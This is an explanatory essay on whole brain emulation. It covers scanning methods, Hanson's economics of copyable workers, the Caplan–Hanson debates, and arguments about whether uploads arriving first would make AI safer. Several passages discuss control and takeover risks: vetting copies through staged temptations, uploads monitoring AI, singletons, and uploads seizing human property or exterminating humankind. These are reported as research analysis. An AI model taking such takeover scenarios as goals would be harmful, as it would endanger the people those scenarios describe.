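# Whole brain emulation as a route to a human-paced takeoff and stable competition

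## What a brain emulation is and why the order of arrival matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into software. The program would reproduce the brain's working parts and their connections closely enough to behave as that brain would. Writers usually call a person in this form an upload, though the economist Robin Hanson prefers "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, so almost everything written about uploads is argument and rough estimate.

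Brain emulation attracts neuroscientists who want to test their theories and people who want to outlive their bodies. Some writers have also hoped that uploads would arrive before human-level AI. Human-level AI here means AI that can do almost all the mental work people do and that engineers have designed or trained without copying any particular brain. If uploads came first, the first minds to think at machine speed would be people, with human motives and a lifetime's experience of human law. Uploads that arrived after AI might be too late to matter.

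### From a preserved brain to a running program

The usual proposal starts with a dead brain. Technicians chemically preserve the tissue's structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images, traces every neuron through the stack, and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, to produce a wiring diagram. Neuroscientists then assign each part of the diagram a mathematical model of how its type works, such as how a type of neuron responds to incoming signals or how a type of synapse strengthens or weakens with use. Finally, a computer runs all the models together, supplies them with sights and sounds, and turns their output into the movements of a robot or a simulated body.

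Emulation needs brain scanning, models of how neurons work, and computing power. Salamon lists these three inputs in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon guessed that the neuron models would arrive last.

Nothing in the list requires a theory of intelligence. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting, which means moving existing software to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing why it works, provided they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of synapses, cells and small clusters of cells. Building AI from scratch is more like writing a new program to do the same job, which requires knowing how the job is done. Hanson thought science might understand the small parts of the brain long before anyone understood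 the whole, in which case people could copy a brain before they knew how to design an AI.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, concede that emulators would need some understanding of brain function, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. They also assume what they call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between the whole brain and the single atom is a level below which the fine workings stop affecting behaviour, so that a simple rule can stand in for them. Computers have such a level, since one can imitate a chip's logic without modelling its electrons. Whether brains have one is an open empirical question, and if they do not, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the level somewhere between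 the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but the poll only shows expert opinion at the time. *Everything and More*, a paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, argues that if neurochemistry matters in ways that a wiring diagram leaves out, the road to emulation is much less clear than its advocates suggest.

An emulation also differs from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had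 none. By this standard, today's language models are AI built from scratch, even when they sound human.

Every known method of scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe structural mapping as inherently destructive, and physics gives some reason to expect that to remain true. The workshop participants wanted a resolution of 5 nanometres, but according to Sandberg and Bostrom, the diffusion of water in living tissue limits magnetic resonance imaging to about 7,700 nanometres. The first uploads would therefore come from people who had already died or who accepted the loss of their biological brain. These uploads would probably wake with a gap in memory, since a scan of fixed tissue misses anything the brain held only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that the gap would be worse than that, because people revived after near-drowning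 in cold water are still themselves even though their brain activity stopped for a time.

Whether an emulation would be conscious matters a great deal to what people would owe it, and philosophers disagree about the answer. But the arguments about law, competition and the pace of change can proceed without one, because they depend on how emulations behave. Hanson observed that an accurate emulation has to act as if it feels, since it acts as the original did. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) likewise argues that emulations close enough in function to human brains could replace people in almost any mental work, whether or not anyone credits them with mental states.

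### What becomes possible once a mind is software

An accurate brain emulation would still have a person's habits and loyalties, but several facts about human life that law and economics are based on would no longer hold.

The largest change is that operators could copy uploads. They could read out an upload's state and write it into a second machine while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. Copies would need no childhood or schooling. If one upload were a trained contract lawyer, to use Hanson's example, the supply of contract lawyers would depend on how fast factories could build hardware and who would pay for it. Hanson also foresaw problems for institutions, such as which copies to punish for one copy's crime and how to apply "one man, one vote" when voters can copy themselves.

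Saving is nearly as important. A saved state is a stored snapshot from which an upload can be restarted or copied. It can serve as a backup, so an upload who lost a body and its hardware in an accident would lose only the time since the last save. Shulman also imagines an employer who saves an upload at a moment of peak alertness, starts a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is finished, so that no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour, based on how widely human performance varies with fatigue and distraction. The drawback is that employers would be deleting enormous numbers of short-lived people, or of things that behave exactly like people.

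Restarting uploads from a saved state can be used to control them as well as to make them more productive. An organisation could put a thousand copies of one upload through staged temptations, see which situations corrupted them, and then employ only copies restarted from the saved state that had passed. Salamon thought this could help build unusually trustworthy teams, and joked in the same talk that Big Brother could use it to keep a person's goals from changing.

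Editing an emulation would be harder because the brain wasn't designed to be easy to modify. Salamon likened it to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that changes tend to break it. Experimenters could still alter copies in ways that mimic drugs or surgery, discard the failures and keep any version that worked. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Editing matters here because it is one way uploads might stop being human, and the hope placed in them depends on their staying human.

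Theft is another risk. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions of illicit copies and torture them into slave labour, and the torture would leave no physical marks.

### Subjective time and takeoff

Software can also run at different speeds. An upload's speedup is how many times faster it runs than a biological human brain. At a speedup of ten, an upload experiences ten years of subjective time in one calendar year, so it has fifty subjective years to think about how to respond to a rival's five-year project.

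If, for illustration, computers doubled in speed every two calendar years, and an upload that started at human speed moved to each new machine as it appeared, it would live two subjective years on the first machine, four on the second and eight on the third, or fourteen subjective years in six calendar years. A biological human would see computers get much faster over that period, but the upload would not, because it would speed up along with them. A machine four times as fast does four times as much work in each calendar second, but the upload running on it also experiences four times as many seconds. In subjective time, the machine is therefore no faster than before, and each doubling takes longer to arrive than the last.

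Takeoff is the period in which machine minds go from roughly human ability to far more, and people disagree about how long and how abrupt it would be. A takeoff is human-paced if those steering it experience change at a rate they can follow, even if it looks like an explosion from outside. Change over a few calendar years could bewilder biological humans but seem rather slow to uploads.

Running faster than a human brain would have awkward side effects for an upload. Hanson calculated that an upload running about 260 times faster than usual would need a body roughly 7 millimetres tall to match its brain, assuming very advanced nanoscale computers and a brain model that takes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second at normal speed. Distances would feel longer to it, and messages would seem slower. An early upload would also have few colleagues who could keep up, since most of the people and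 machinery around it would still move at the old pace.

### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the first hints of emulation to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing the brain cell by cell. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a technical version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain, modelling each portion in software and then removing it. His motive partly anticipated the later hope for emulation. *Dualism Through Reductionism* presents transferring the mind into software as an answer to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people, who can stay involved only by keeping up with the technologies of thought.

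In his 1994 essay, Hanson shifted the focus from the patient to the economy and asked what would follow if anyone could copy a skilled worker. The question of pace became prominent in late 2008, when Hanson debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expected AI built from scratch to improve itself very abruptly. According to LessWrong, they discussed the likelihood of a sudden takeoff, the future of emulation, and machines that improve their own design. In his 22 November post, *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is slang for an abrupt takeoff), Hanson described the course he thought a takeoff would most likely follow. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected the debate as a book in 2013.

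Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in the same year as the debate. They left social consequences aside and examined the engineering that emulation would require. They wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolated technology might reach, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found large advances in recording, mapping and modelling the brains of small animals, but fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on emulation. AI had moved much faster. Their co-author Schons (2025) wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that language models had by then surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks.

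### The hopeful argument and four views of it

The argument for welcoming uploads as a route to a calm transition has three premises. It is reconstructed from the work of several authors and should not be attributed in full to any one of them.

1. Uploads arrive before human-level AI.
2. Uploads speed up along with the computers they run on, so that technology does not outrun them.
3. Uploads are human in their motives, so human institutions such as law, trade and treaties can govern the competition between them.

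If all three premises hold, takeoff is human-paced and the rivalry within it stays stable. Hanson offers the first only as a supposition that AI may prove one of the hardest design problems people ever face, and that hardware to match the brain may exist well before anyone knows how to program it. For the second, Salamon repeated Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every eighteen months, and remarked that for uploads the decline would stop. For the third, Salamon points out in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so planners could choose candidates for emulation and design institutions for them in advance.

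Neither Hanson nor Salamon concludes that emulation would lead to a human-paced takeoff and stable competition. Hanson's essay predicts a sharp transition with falling wages, and Salamon said that "Whole Brain Emulation is not a stable state", since people who can design AI can design it sooner when they run faster. The third premise is also questionable because emulations, as software, could be duplicated, rewound and edited. Human institutions developed without people like that, and human motives alone may not be enough to make those institutions suit them.

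Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises it, notes that the order in which emulation's three inputs mature also affects how much warning the world gets. If computing power comes last, the first uploads are slow and expensive, and everyone can see them coming. If a missing piece of neuroscience comes last, there may already be enough computers to run a great many uploads.

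Writers on emulation hold roughly four positions. Hanson expects uploads to compete much as people do now, through markets and under law, and argues that biological humans would do better to accept or tax them than to delay or segregate them. Salamon and Shulman treat emulation as a temporary, unstable stage that might give fast, carefully chosen emulated researchers time to make AI safe. Shulman's 2010 paper argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, and that such groups could more easily found a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The fourth position is that emulation will not help. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, predicts that uploads will come after human-level AI and be slow and expensive when they do. *A case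 that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that a half-finished emulation project would mostly teach people how to build more capable AI.

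## The case that uploads would compete under ordinary law and markets

Hanson supposes that emulation works and is cheap, then uses textbook economics to work out what would follow. Most of his conclusions come from one change, that factories could make workers. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, he took lightly regulated supply and demand as his reference point because economists predict best there, without ruling out regulation or concentrated power. He mostly assumes familiar law, under which owners keep their property, lenders can collect their debts, and uploads can take paid work. His 2008 post *Emulations Go Foom* applied these economics to a race between rival projects, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) described the resulting society in more detail.

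### How copying lowers pay

In 1994 Hanson began with a single upload who has a trade. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, possessions and spouse, and the copy would start with nothing. If she cares only whether the copy would find its life worth living, her answer depends on what the copy can earn. If the trade pays well enough, the copy can even start with a loan for the machine it runs on and still come out ahead.

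The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 biological accountants earn $90,000 a year each, and an upload called Ana can do the same work at the same speed. A machine that can run her costs $20,000. Repaying a five-year loan for the machine at 8 per cent interest costs about $5,000 a year, and power and bandwidth cost another $3,000. The subsistence wage is therefore about $8,000 a year. Ana wants her copies to have a little more than that, so she sets her minimum wage at $10,000.

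Deciding to make a first copy is easy for Ana while accountants earn $90,000. But each new copy adds to the supply of accountants and lowers the going rate. Suppose customers buy about 1.5 per cent more accounting for every 1 per cent drop in price, and a second upload, Ben, is just as good at the job but thinks life on less than $22,500 would not be worth living.

| Going rate | Accountants in work | Total pay | Who still wants to add copies |
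|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 10,000 | $0.9 billion | Ana and Ben |
| $22,500 | 80,000 | $1.8 billion | Ana |
| $10,000 | 270,000 | $2.7 billion | Nobody |

By the time Ana stops copying herself, there are 27 times as many accountants as before, and nearly all of them are copies of Ana. The biological accountants and Ben's copies have had to find something else to do. Hanson reached the same result for contract lawyers. Their pay falls to about the lowest level that any one capable upload will accept, and that upload's copies take a large share of the jobs.

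Pay would fall from $22,500 to $10,000 only with competition. If nobody but Ana would work for less than $22,500, her copies would be better off stopping at 80,000 and keeping the higher pay. Hanson therefore assumed there would be too many willing uploads for them to collude, though he expected some copy clans to make copying decisions centrally to keep prices up. In *The Age of Em* he supposes that 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and that engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. He thinks almost all wages would then be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, which for the accountants means up to about $32,000.

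Total wealth still rises. The biological accountants lose at most $900 million a year in pay. Their customers gain about $3.6 billion, $800 million from savings on work they already bought and the rest from work that was too expensive before. Lenders have put $5.4 billion into machines and collect about $1.35 billion a year, roughly a fifth of it interest. If customers responded less to price, the gain would be smaller.

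Hanson expected uploads to displace workers in some trades sooner than in others. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose work before janitors did. People also learn most jobs largely by working alongside colleagues, so trades in which no upload had experience would be safe for a while. That protection would be temporary, because a lender could pay to train one copy and recover the cost from later copies.

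### Why a few people could fill most jobs

Hanson conceded that if uploads kept typical human values, they would stop copying themselves while wages were still well above subsistence. But uploads who accept low pay would make more copies, and each copy would start with the same attitude to pay, so that attitude would spread. This kind of selection takes many generations in biological humans, whose children differ from them. Among uploads, it could happen as fast as factories build hardware.

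Lenders would speed up the spread of uploads who suit this economy. To get their money back, they would look for capable people who will work hard for little and adapt to strange circumstances. They would also prefer people who don't much mind deletion. Hanson imagined a venture in which a copy might earn a great deal but will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Some uploads would see that loss as death and refuse. Others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copy. The second group would take more of the profitable gambles, so their outlook would spread.

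In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies like the ones Shulman imagined, which Hanson calls "spurs", do most of the work. Many last about an hour, and he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. In his 2012 talk, he described a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life, though the plumber's copies have spent nearly all their time at work.

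Hanson expects selection to favour clans that earn the highest long-run return and spend little on anything that doesn't add to it. Poverty itself would be no advantage, since a clan that copied itself recklessly would grow quickly and then lose its money. Members of the winning clans would be about as elite as today's heads of state or Olympic champions, and might work twelve hours of each subjective day.

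Any estimate of how few originals would be enough is a guess. Hanson wrote of a few dozen in 1994, a few hundred in 2012 and 1,000 clans in the book. The number would depend on the cost of scanning and on how far the best worker in each trade outperforms the next best.

### Employees or property

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubted that employers would select only for hard work. In ten criticisms he published on Econlib in June 2016, he argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and could use threats of pain to make them work.

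In a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan later argued that most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not either. The humans in charge would choose which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. In a July post, also on Econlib, Caplan added that, moral and legal barriers aside, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they cannot tell how much a worker is capable of. With uploads, he argued, they could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and recording the results. They could then punish any later copy that fell short.

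If Caplan is right, human law would govern uploads much as it governs livestock. The competition might still be stable, and Caplan thought docile uploads would pose no serious threat to humankind. But it would not be the competition among free people described in the hopeful argument.

Hanson had two answers. The first is that when wages are low, owning workers brings little extra profit. An owner who gave Ana's copies nothing beyond their running costs would save only $2,000 a year on each. *Caplan on Age of Em* gives his second answer, that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour. The best comparison for uploads is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody thinks torture would improve their work. Hanson concluded only that there was no good reason to expect most uploads to be slaves, not that they would be free. He then read about the economics of slavery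 and still found no support for Caplan's view, although the economic historian Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), called some of Hanson's summary simply wrong.

The first answer is weaker if fear raises output. If fear made each copy produce 50% more, the owner would gain another $5,000 a year, far more than the saving on wages. The dispute therefore depends on whether fear improves skilled work. Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under fear of execution. Hanson replied that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity.

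They also disagreed about how much this matters. Caplan wrote on Econlib that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson said in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the docility of uploads mattered little for most of the book. He has a point about the number of workers, since an owner would also keep making copies until the last one barely covered its costs. But if contracts and courts are to keep the peace, it matters a great deal whether uploads can use them.

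### An economy that doubles every month

Today factories make machines quickly, but people take about two decades to raise and train, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. Hanson says this is why the world economy doubles only about every fifteen years. Once factories can make workers too, labour and machines grow together, and economic growth is limited by how fast factories can reproduce themselves and their contents.

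He estimated that speed in two ways, the first based on manufacturing. In a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in his 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Hanson says that factories today take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also cites a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

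The second estimate comes from history. Growth sped up greatly when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would produce a doubling time between a week and a month. Hanson uses one month as the book's working figure.

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two. But he also expects a typical upload to run at 1,000 times human speed, so each doubling would take 83 subjective years, longer than our economy takes to double now. He attributes most of the growth to stronger competition and to factories that can produce labour, and little of it to fast thinking itself.

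The forecast also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that no global authority restricts copying, that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond small changes, and that AI built from scratch is less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive.

Caplan called the growth estimate the book's craziest claim and said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He thought zoning alone might prevent that, as might regulators, scarce resources or any essential task that uploads did badly and left to biological humans. Hanson replied that the same objection would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth. A city or nation that cleared the obstacles might soon dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to clear them.

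Hanson's reply makes it plausible that growth would speed up at some point, but it does little to support a figure of one month. If the electricity supply could double only once a year, and nobody found a way to run uploads on less power, the number of uploads could double no faster. The historical estimate rests on two earlier jumps, and Hanson called it a weak clue.

### Who would own the growth

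Biological humans would compete with uploads for work, so their wages would fall too, to less than it costs to keep a human body alive. Hanson hopes they will own assets. If most people held a similar mix, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, their investments could gain more than they lost in wages. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 in assets that merely kept pace with it would become about $41 million in a year, and the owner could keep getting richer without working.

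That does not help people whose only asset is their ability to work. Hanson suggested in 1994 that, before uploads arrived, people might sell shares of their future wages and invest the money in mutual funds. He expected that many would not bother and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

Owners would also need their property rights to survive. Hanson compares biological humans to today's retirees, who produce little, but nobody kills them and takes their savings, partly because everyone else relies on the same laws. Caplan replied that uploads would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over that year would be about 40 per cent.

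The 40 per cent figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At the book's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only forty, which lowers the chance to about 18 per cent over one year and a third over two. Caplan assumes the 0.5 per cent figure and treats each generation as an independent risk, whereas a legal order might grow stronger or weaker with age. Still, biological humans would be relying on laws that had to last for thousands of subjective years.

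Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the era ended. The two economists debated in October 2016, and Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance that uploads would exterminate humankind within a year of their creation. Hanson said in a comment on Econlib that he had meant this as an upper limit, though even that is high for the leading advocate of the view that uploads would compete under ordinary law.

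### What competition might strip away

Alexander accepted most of the book's economics but worried about what would happen to the workers. Hanson allows for small changes to emulated minds, and mentions that uploads might suppress their sexual desire to save time. Alexander expected employers to go much further. They could simulate stimulants that act only on chosen parts of the brain, with no body to harm, and control the worker's reward centre, the circuitry that makes experiences feel good. Such a worker would think only about the task. Alexander saw this as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. In it, firms replace their workers with machines, then their managers, their investors and finally their customers, until companies trade only with one another and nobody benefits.

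In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson responded that ordinary human habits are useful. He argued that breaks make even motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities, and that workers who focus only on their task often lose out to those who build relationships with colleagues. Alexander held a demanding job and still wrote long essays, so he was the kind of person an upload economy would want to copy largely unchanged. This argument is convincing for managers and researchers, but less so for spurs, who would do most of the work, because a copy that exists for an hour has no career to look after and little time to notice anything.

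*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways in which unrestrained competition could go wrong while the economy kept growing. In the first, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Uploads start buying in arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives, because specialists do each of these better. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, and perhaps nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but evolution favours endless drudgery over friendship, play and art.

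Bostrom argued that nothing guarantees against either outcome, though he did not predict them, and he gave three reasons why a free market might not prevent them. Efficient agents that care only about growth might rob others or change the law in their own favour. People's values might drift. And although everyone might want rich human lives to continue, each person would leave others to pay for them. Taxes and subsidies could correct this, but a country that imposed them would fall behind one that did not. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton could steer the process.

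Bostrom's first scenario conflicts with Hanson's forecast less than it seems to, because its modules belong to a later period than the one Hanson describes. Hanson assumes that nobody can usefully take emulated minds apart, and he said in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds. By his reckoning, that could happen within a year or two of the first cheap uploads, so ordinary markets might preserve human minds for only a short calendar time. The drudgery could start sooner, since it requires only the selection that Hanson predicts.

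### Hanson's odds as AI advanced

Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that his scenario had at least a one per cent chance of happening. In *The Age of Em*, he expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his main assumptions held. He also expected it to be useful for a smaller share of all futures, at least 10 per cent in the version Alexander quoted and at least 5 per cent in the version Hanson quoted later.

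Hanson raised the figure to 80 per cent in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an undated post written when Windows 10 was the current version. He argued that old technologies tend to survive wherever the work is varied: people still walk although they have cars, and build with wood although they have steel. People are losing jobs to software partly because their brains are confined to slow biological hardware. Uploads would run on the same hardware as other software, and could win back many of those jobs. Hanson thought that even if uploads earned only 10 per cent of world income, *The Age of Em* would still describe their world fairly well.

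By this argument, uploads would no longer need to arrive before AI took over most mental work. But Hanson assumed that AI would improve gradually, through many separate tools, and that no single team would invent a system able to do nearly all mental work better than everyone else.

Hanson has since continued to describe emulation as a distant prospect. According to a summary of *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), his talk at a workshop on brain emulation, the emulation era may begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected AI to bring much faster growth within the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". The topics listed for his undated interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include how uploads compare with language models and the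 prospect of full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years.

Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when the Foresight Institute recorded his talk *The Age of EM* at its Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico, but he otherwise seems to have moved on to other subjects. He published a dozen posts between mid-September and late October 2026. Most were about cultural and moral drift, one urged readers not to treat AIs as outsiders, and none had emulation in its title. His 80 per cent estimate therefore appears to be his most recent, and he made it before language models had passed humans at many cognitive tasks.

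## The case that uploads would give people more time to make AI safe

Hanson expects the upload era to last only a calendar year or two. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman asked whether people could use a period like that to make AI safe. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. According to AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011), Salamon presented their answer on 4 August 2011 in a session on the ethics of advanced AI. MIRI (2014) released the video, slides and transcript two and a half years later.

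The hope was already popular among people who worried about AI. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI, according to Salamon's abstract for the talk. In the talk, Salamon tried to explain why they might be right, using arguments and an example but no model or data.

### An unstable stage that might still help

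Salamon sorted possible futures by whether they would last. Four of them would: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, and an intelligence explosion that they don't. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. The present will not last, because research continues. A world of uploads would not last either, because the uploads would eventually build AI or research would permanently stop. The case for emulation is that a world of uploads might be more likely than today's world to lead to a good outcome.

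Salamon thought uploads would probably be safer than AI built from scratch, partly because an upload would start with a person's goals. AI built from scratch could have almost any goal, and most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale to suit a goal would kill people. Human goals can be dangerous too, which Salamon illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

Salamon thought psychology would let people plan ahead. That planning would help most in an arms race, where each project is tempted to give up safety for speed, because safeguards prepared beforehand delay the leader less.

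Uploads could be tested repeatedly from a saved state, and copies that passed could fill narrow, carefully designed roles. Salamon compared the result to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and called the image dystopian. According to the talk, though, moral objections might prevent anyone from doing this.

Salamon also suggested that uploads might care more about the long term. They need not die of old age, so they would have more to lose from a distant disaster. They would also have lived through one radical change already, so they might take warnings about the next one more seriously. These are guesses about psychology, and Hanson's economic analysis suggests the opposite. He expects the uploads that prosper to be ones that don't much mind deletion, and many of them to exist for only an hour.

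Many fast uploads could also watch a less human AI more closely than biological humans could. And if uploads sped up along with their hardware, Salamon argued, they would have more time to think for each unit of computing power. They could then develop a deep theory of how an AI works, instead of running crude methods on enormous amounts of hardware as hurried designers would.

### What a four-year lead would be worth

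The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before anyone else. Salamon imagined a project that develops uploads with a similar lead over its rivals and has enough hardware to run them at 1,000 times human speed. The uploads would have about 4,000 subjective years to design safeguards before a rival caught up.

The calculation multiplies the lead by the speedup, so the answer depends heavily on the speed assumed.

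| Speedup | Subjective time in a four-year lead | Subjective time in a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 400 years | 50 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 6 months |

The team would have several thousand years to work at a thousandfold speedup, but only half a career at a fivefold one. The 2026 memo described earlier puts the limit on current hardware at roughly fivefold, though nobody has measured either speed.

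The multiplication also assumes that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose a tenth of the time that safety research takes today is spent waiting for things uploads could not speed up, such as physical experiments. Uploads running a thousand times as fast as humans would then need just over one calendar year to do ten years of today's research, so a four-year lead would be worth about 40 years of ordinary progress. For uploads running five times as fast as humans, the same lead would be worth about 14 years. The faster uploads would make less than three times as much progress as the slower ones, although they would think 200 times as fast.

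Copies could make up for some of the lost speed. Fifty uploads running at five times human speed would do 1,000 years of work during a four-year lead. But fifty people working for 20 years cannot do everything a community could do in 1,000 years, because many ideas build on earlier ones. The leader would also have to use its lead to be careful, even though the same uploads could help it build AI sooner.

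Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive first. Funders can do little to speed up computer hardware, but they could pay for more computational neuroscience. However, better hardware, brain scans and neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI. Salamon also raised the possibility that people could first use a partly controlled AI to develop uploads, which would then design a more capable AI. Salamon concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

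### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom examined the same hope in *Superintelligence* (2014) and was more doubtful. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, he considered three supposed advantages of uploads over AI and found a problem with each.

One argument for uploads is that people understand human minds better than they understand AI. But they know much less about how an altered emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Another argument is that uploads would inherit human values, though these are not always reassuring. Bostrom replied that copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so useful uploads might arrive before trustworthy ones.

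The third advantage is a slower takeoff, though Bostrom did not find it obvious that takeoff would be slower. He suggested two possible reasons in passages collected on the web page *brain emulation*. Emulation might use computers less efficiently than AI does, which would leave a smaller hardware surplus when emulation first worked. And uploads might outdo biological humans only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could also think better. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control. It would also make it more likely that several powers emerged from the takeoff rather than one, which Bostrom thought was probably bad.

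Later writers have sometimes dropped these reservations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the three points as Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulation is a safer path, though it adds that uploads could inherit human aggression and hunger for power. It also reports that a workshop rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

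Bostrom's main objection is that if uploads came first, the world would still have to survive the arrival of AI later, so it would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of uploads carries a 5 per cent risk. Putting uploads first is then safer only if they reduce the later risk from AI to below about 16 per cent. If they reduce it to 10 per cent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent. If they reduce it only to 18 per cent, the total is about 22 per cent, which is higher than the risk of going straight to AI.

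Uploads might reduce the later risk for several reasons. They would already be fast and numerous when AI appeared, so its arrival would be less of a shock. They would also be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are, which should make the AI easier to control. The first group to develop uploads would also gain a longer lead, as in Salamon's example, and might be able to build AI without much interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but *Superintelligence 27* reports that he thought the total risk from both transitions was unclear.

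In his analysis, promoting emulation is more attractive to people who doubt that biological humans can work out how to control AI. The case for promoting it is also stronger if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, because a push for emulation could then change which comes first.

### Uploading the safety researchers

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, proposed putting the idea into practice by uploading AI alignment researchers and running the uploads faster than biological brains. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought the plan might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a written discussion of the plan among davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and a host.

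The microscopes needed for the scan would cost an estimated $120 billion. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. The plan would use a gel to swell the tissue elevenfold in every direction, so that light microscopes could pick out fine detail. The swollen tissue would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. Scanning it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes working at existing speeds, at $200,000 each.

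X-ray scanning might cut equipment costs to about $3 billion, but it is poor at distinguishing the many proteins in a neuron's membrane that shape how the neuron responds. Davidad estimated about a 70 per cent chance that those proteins would delay the project.

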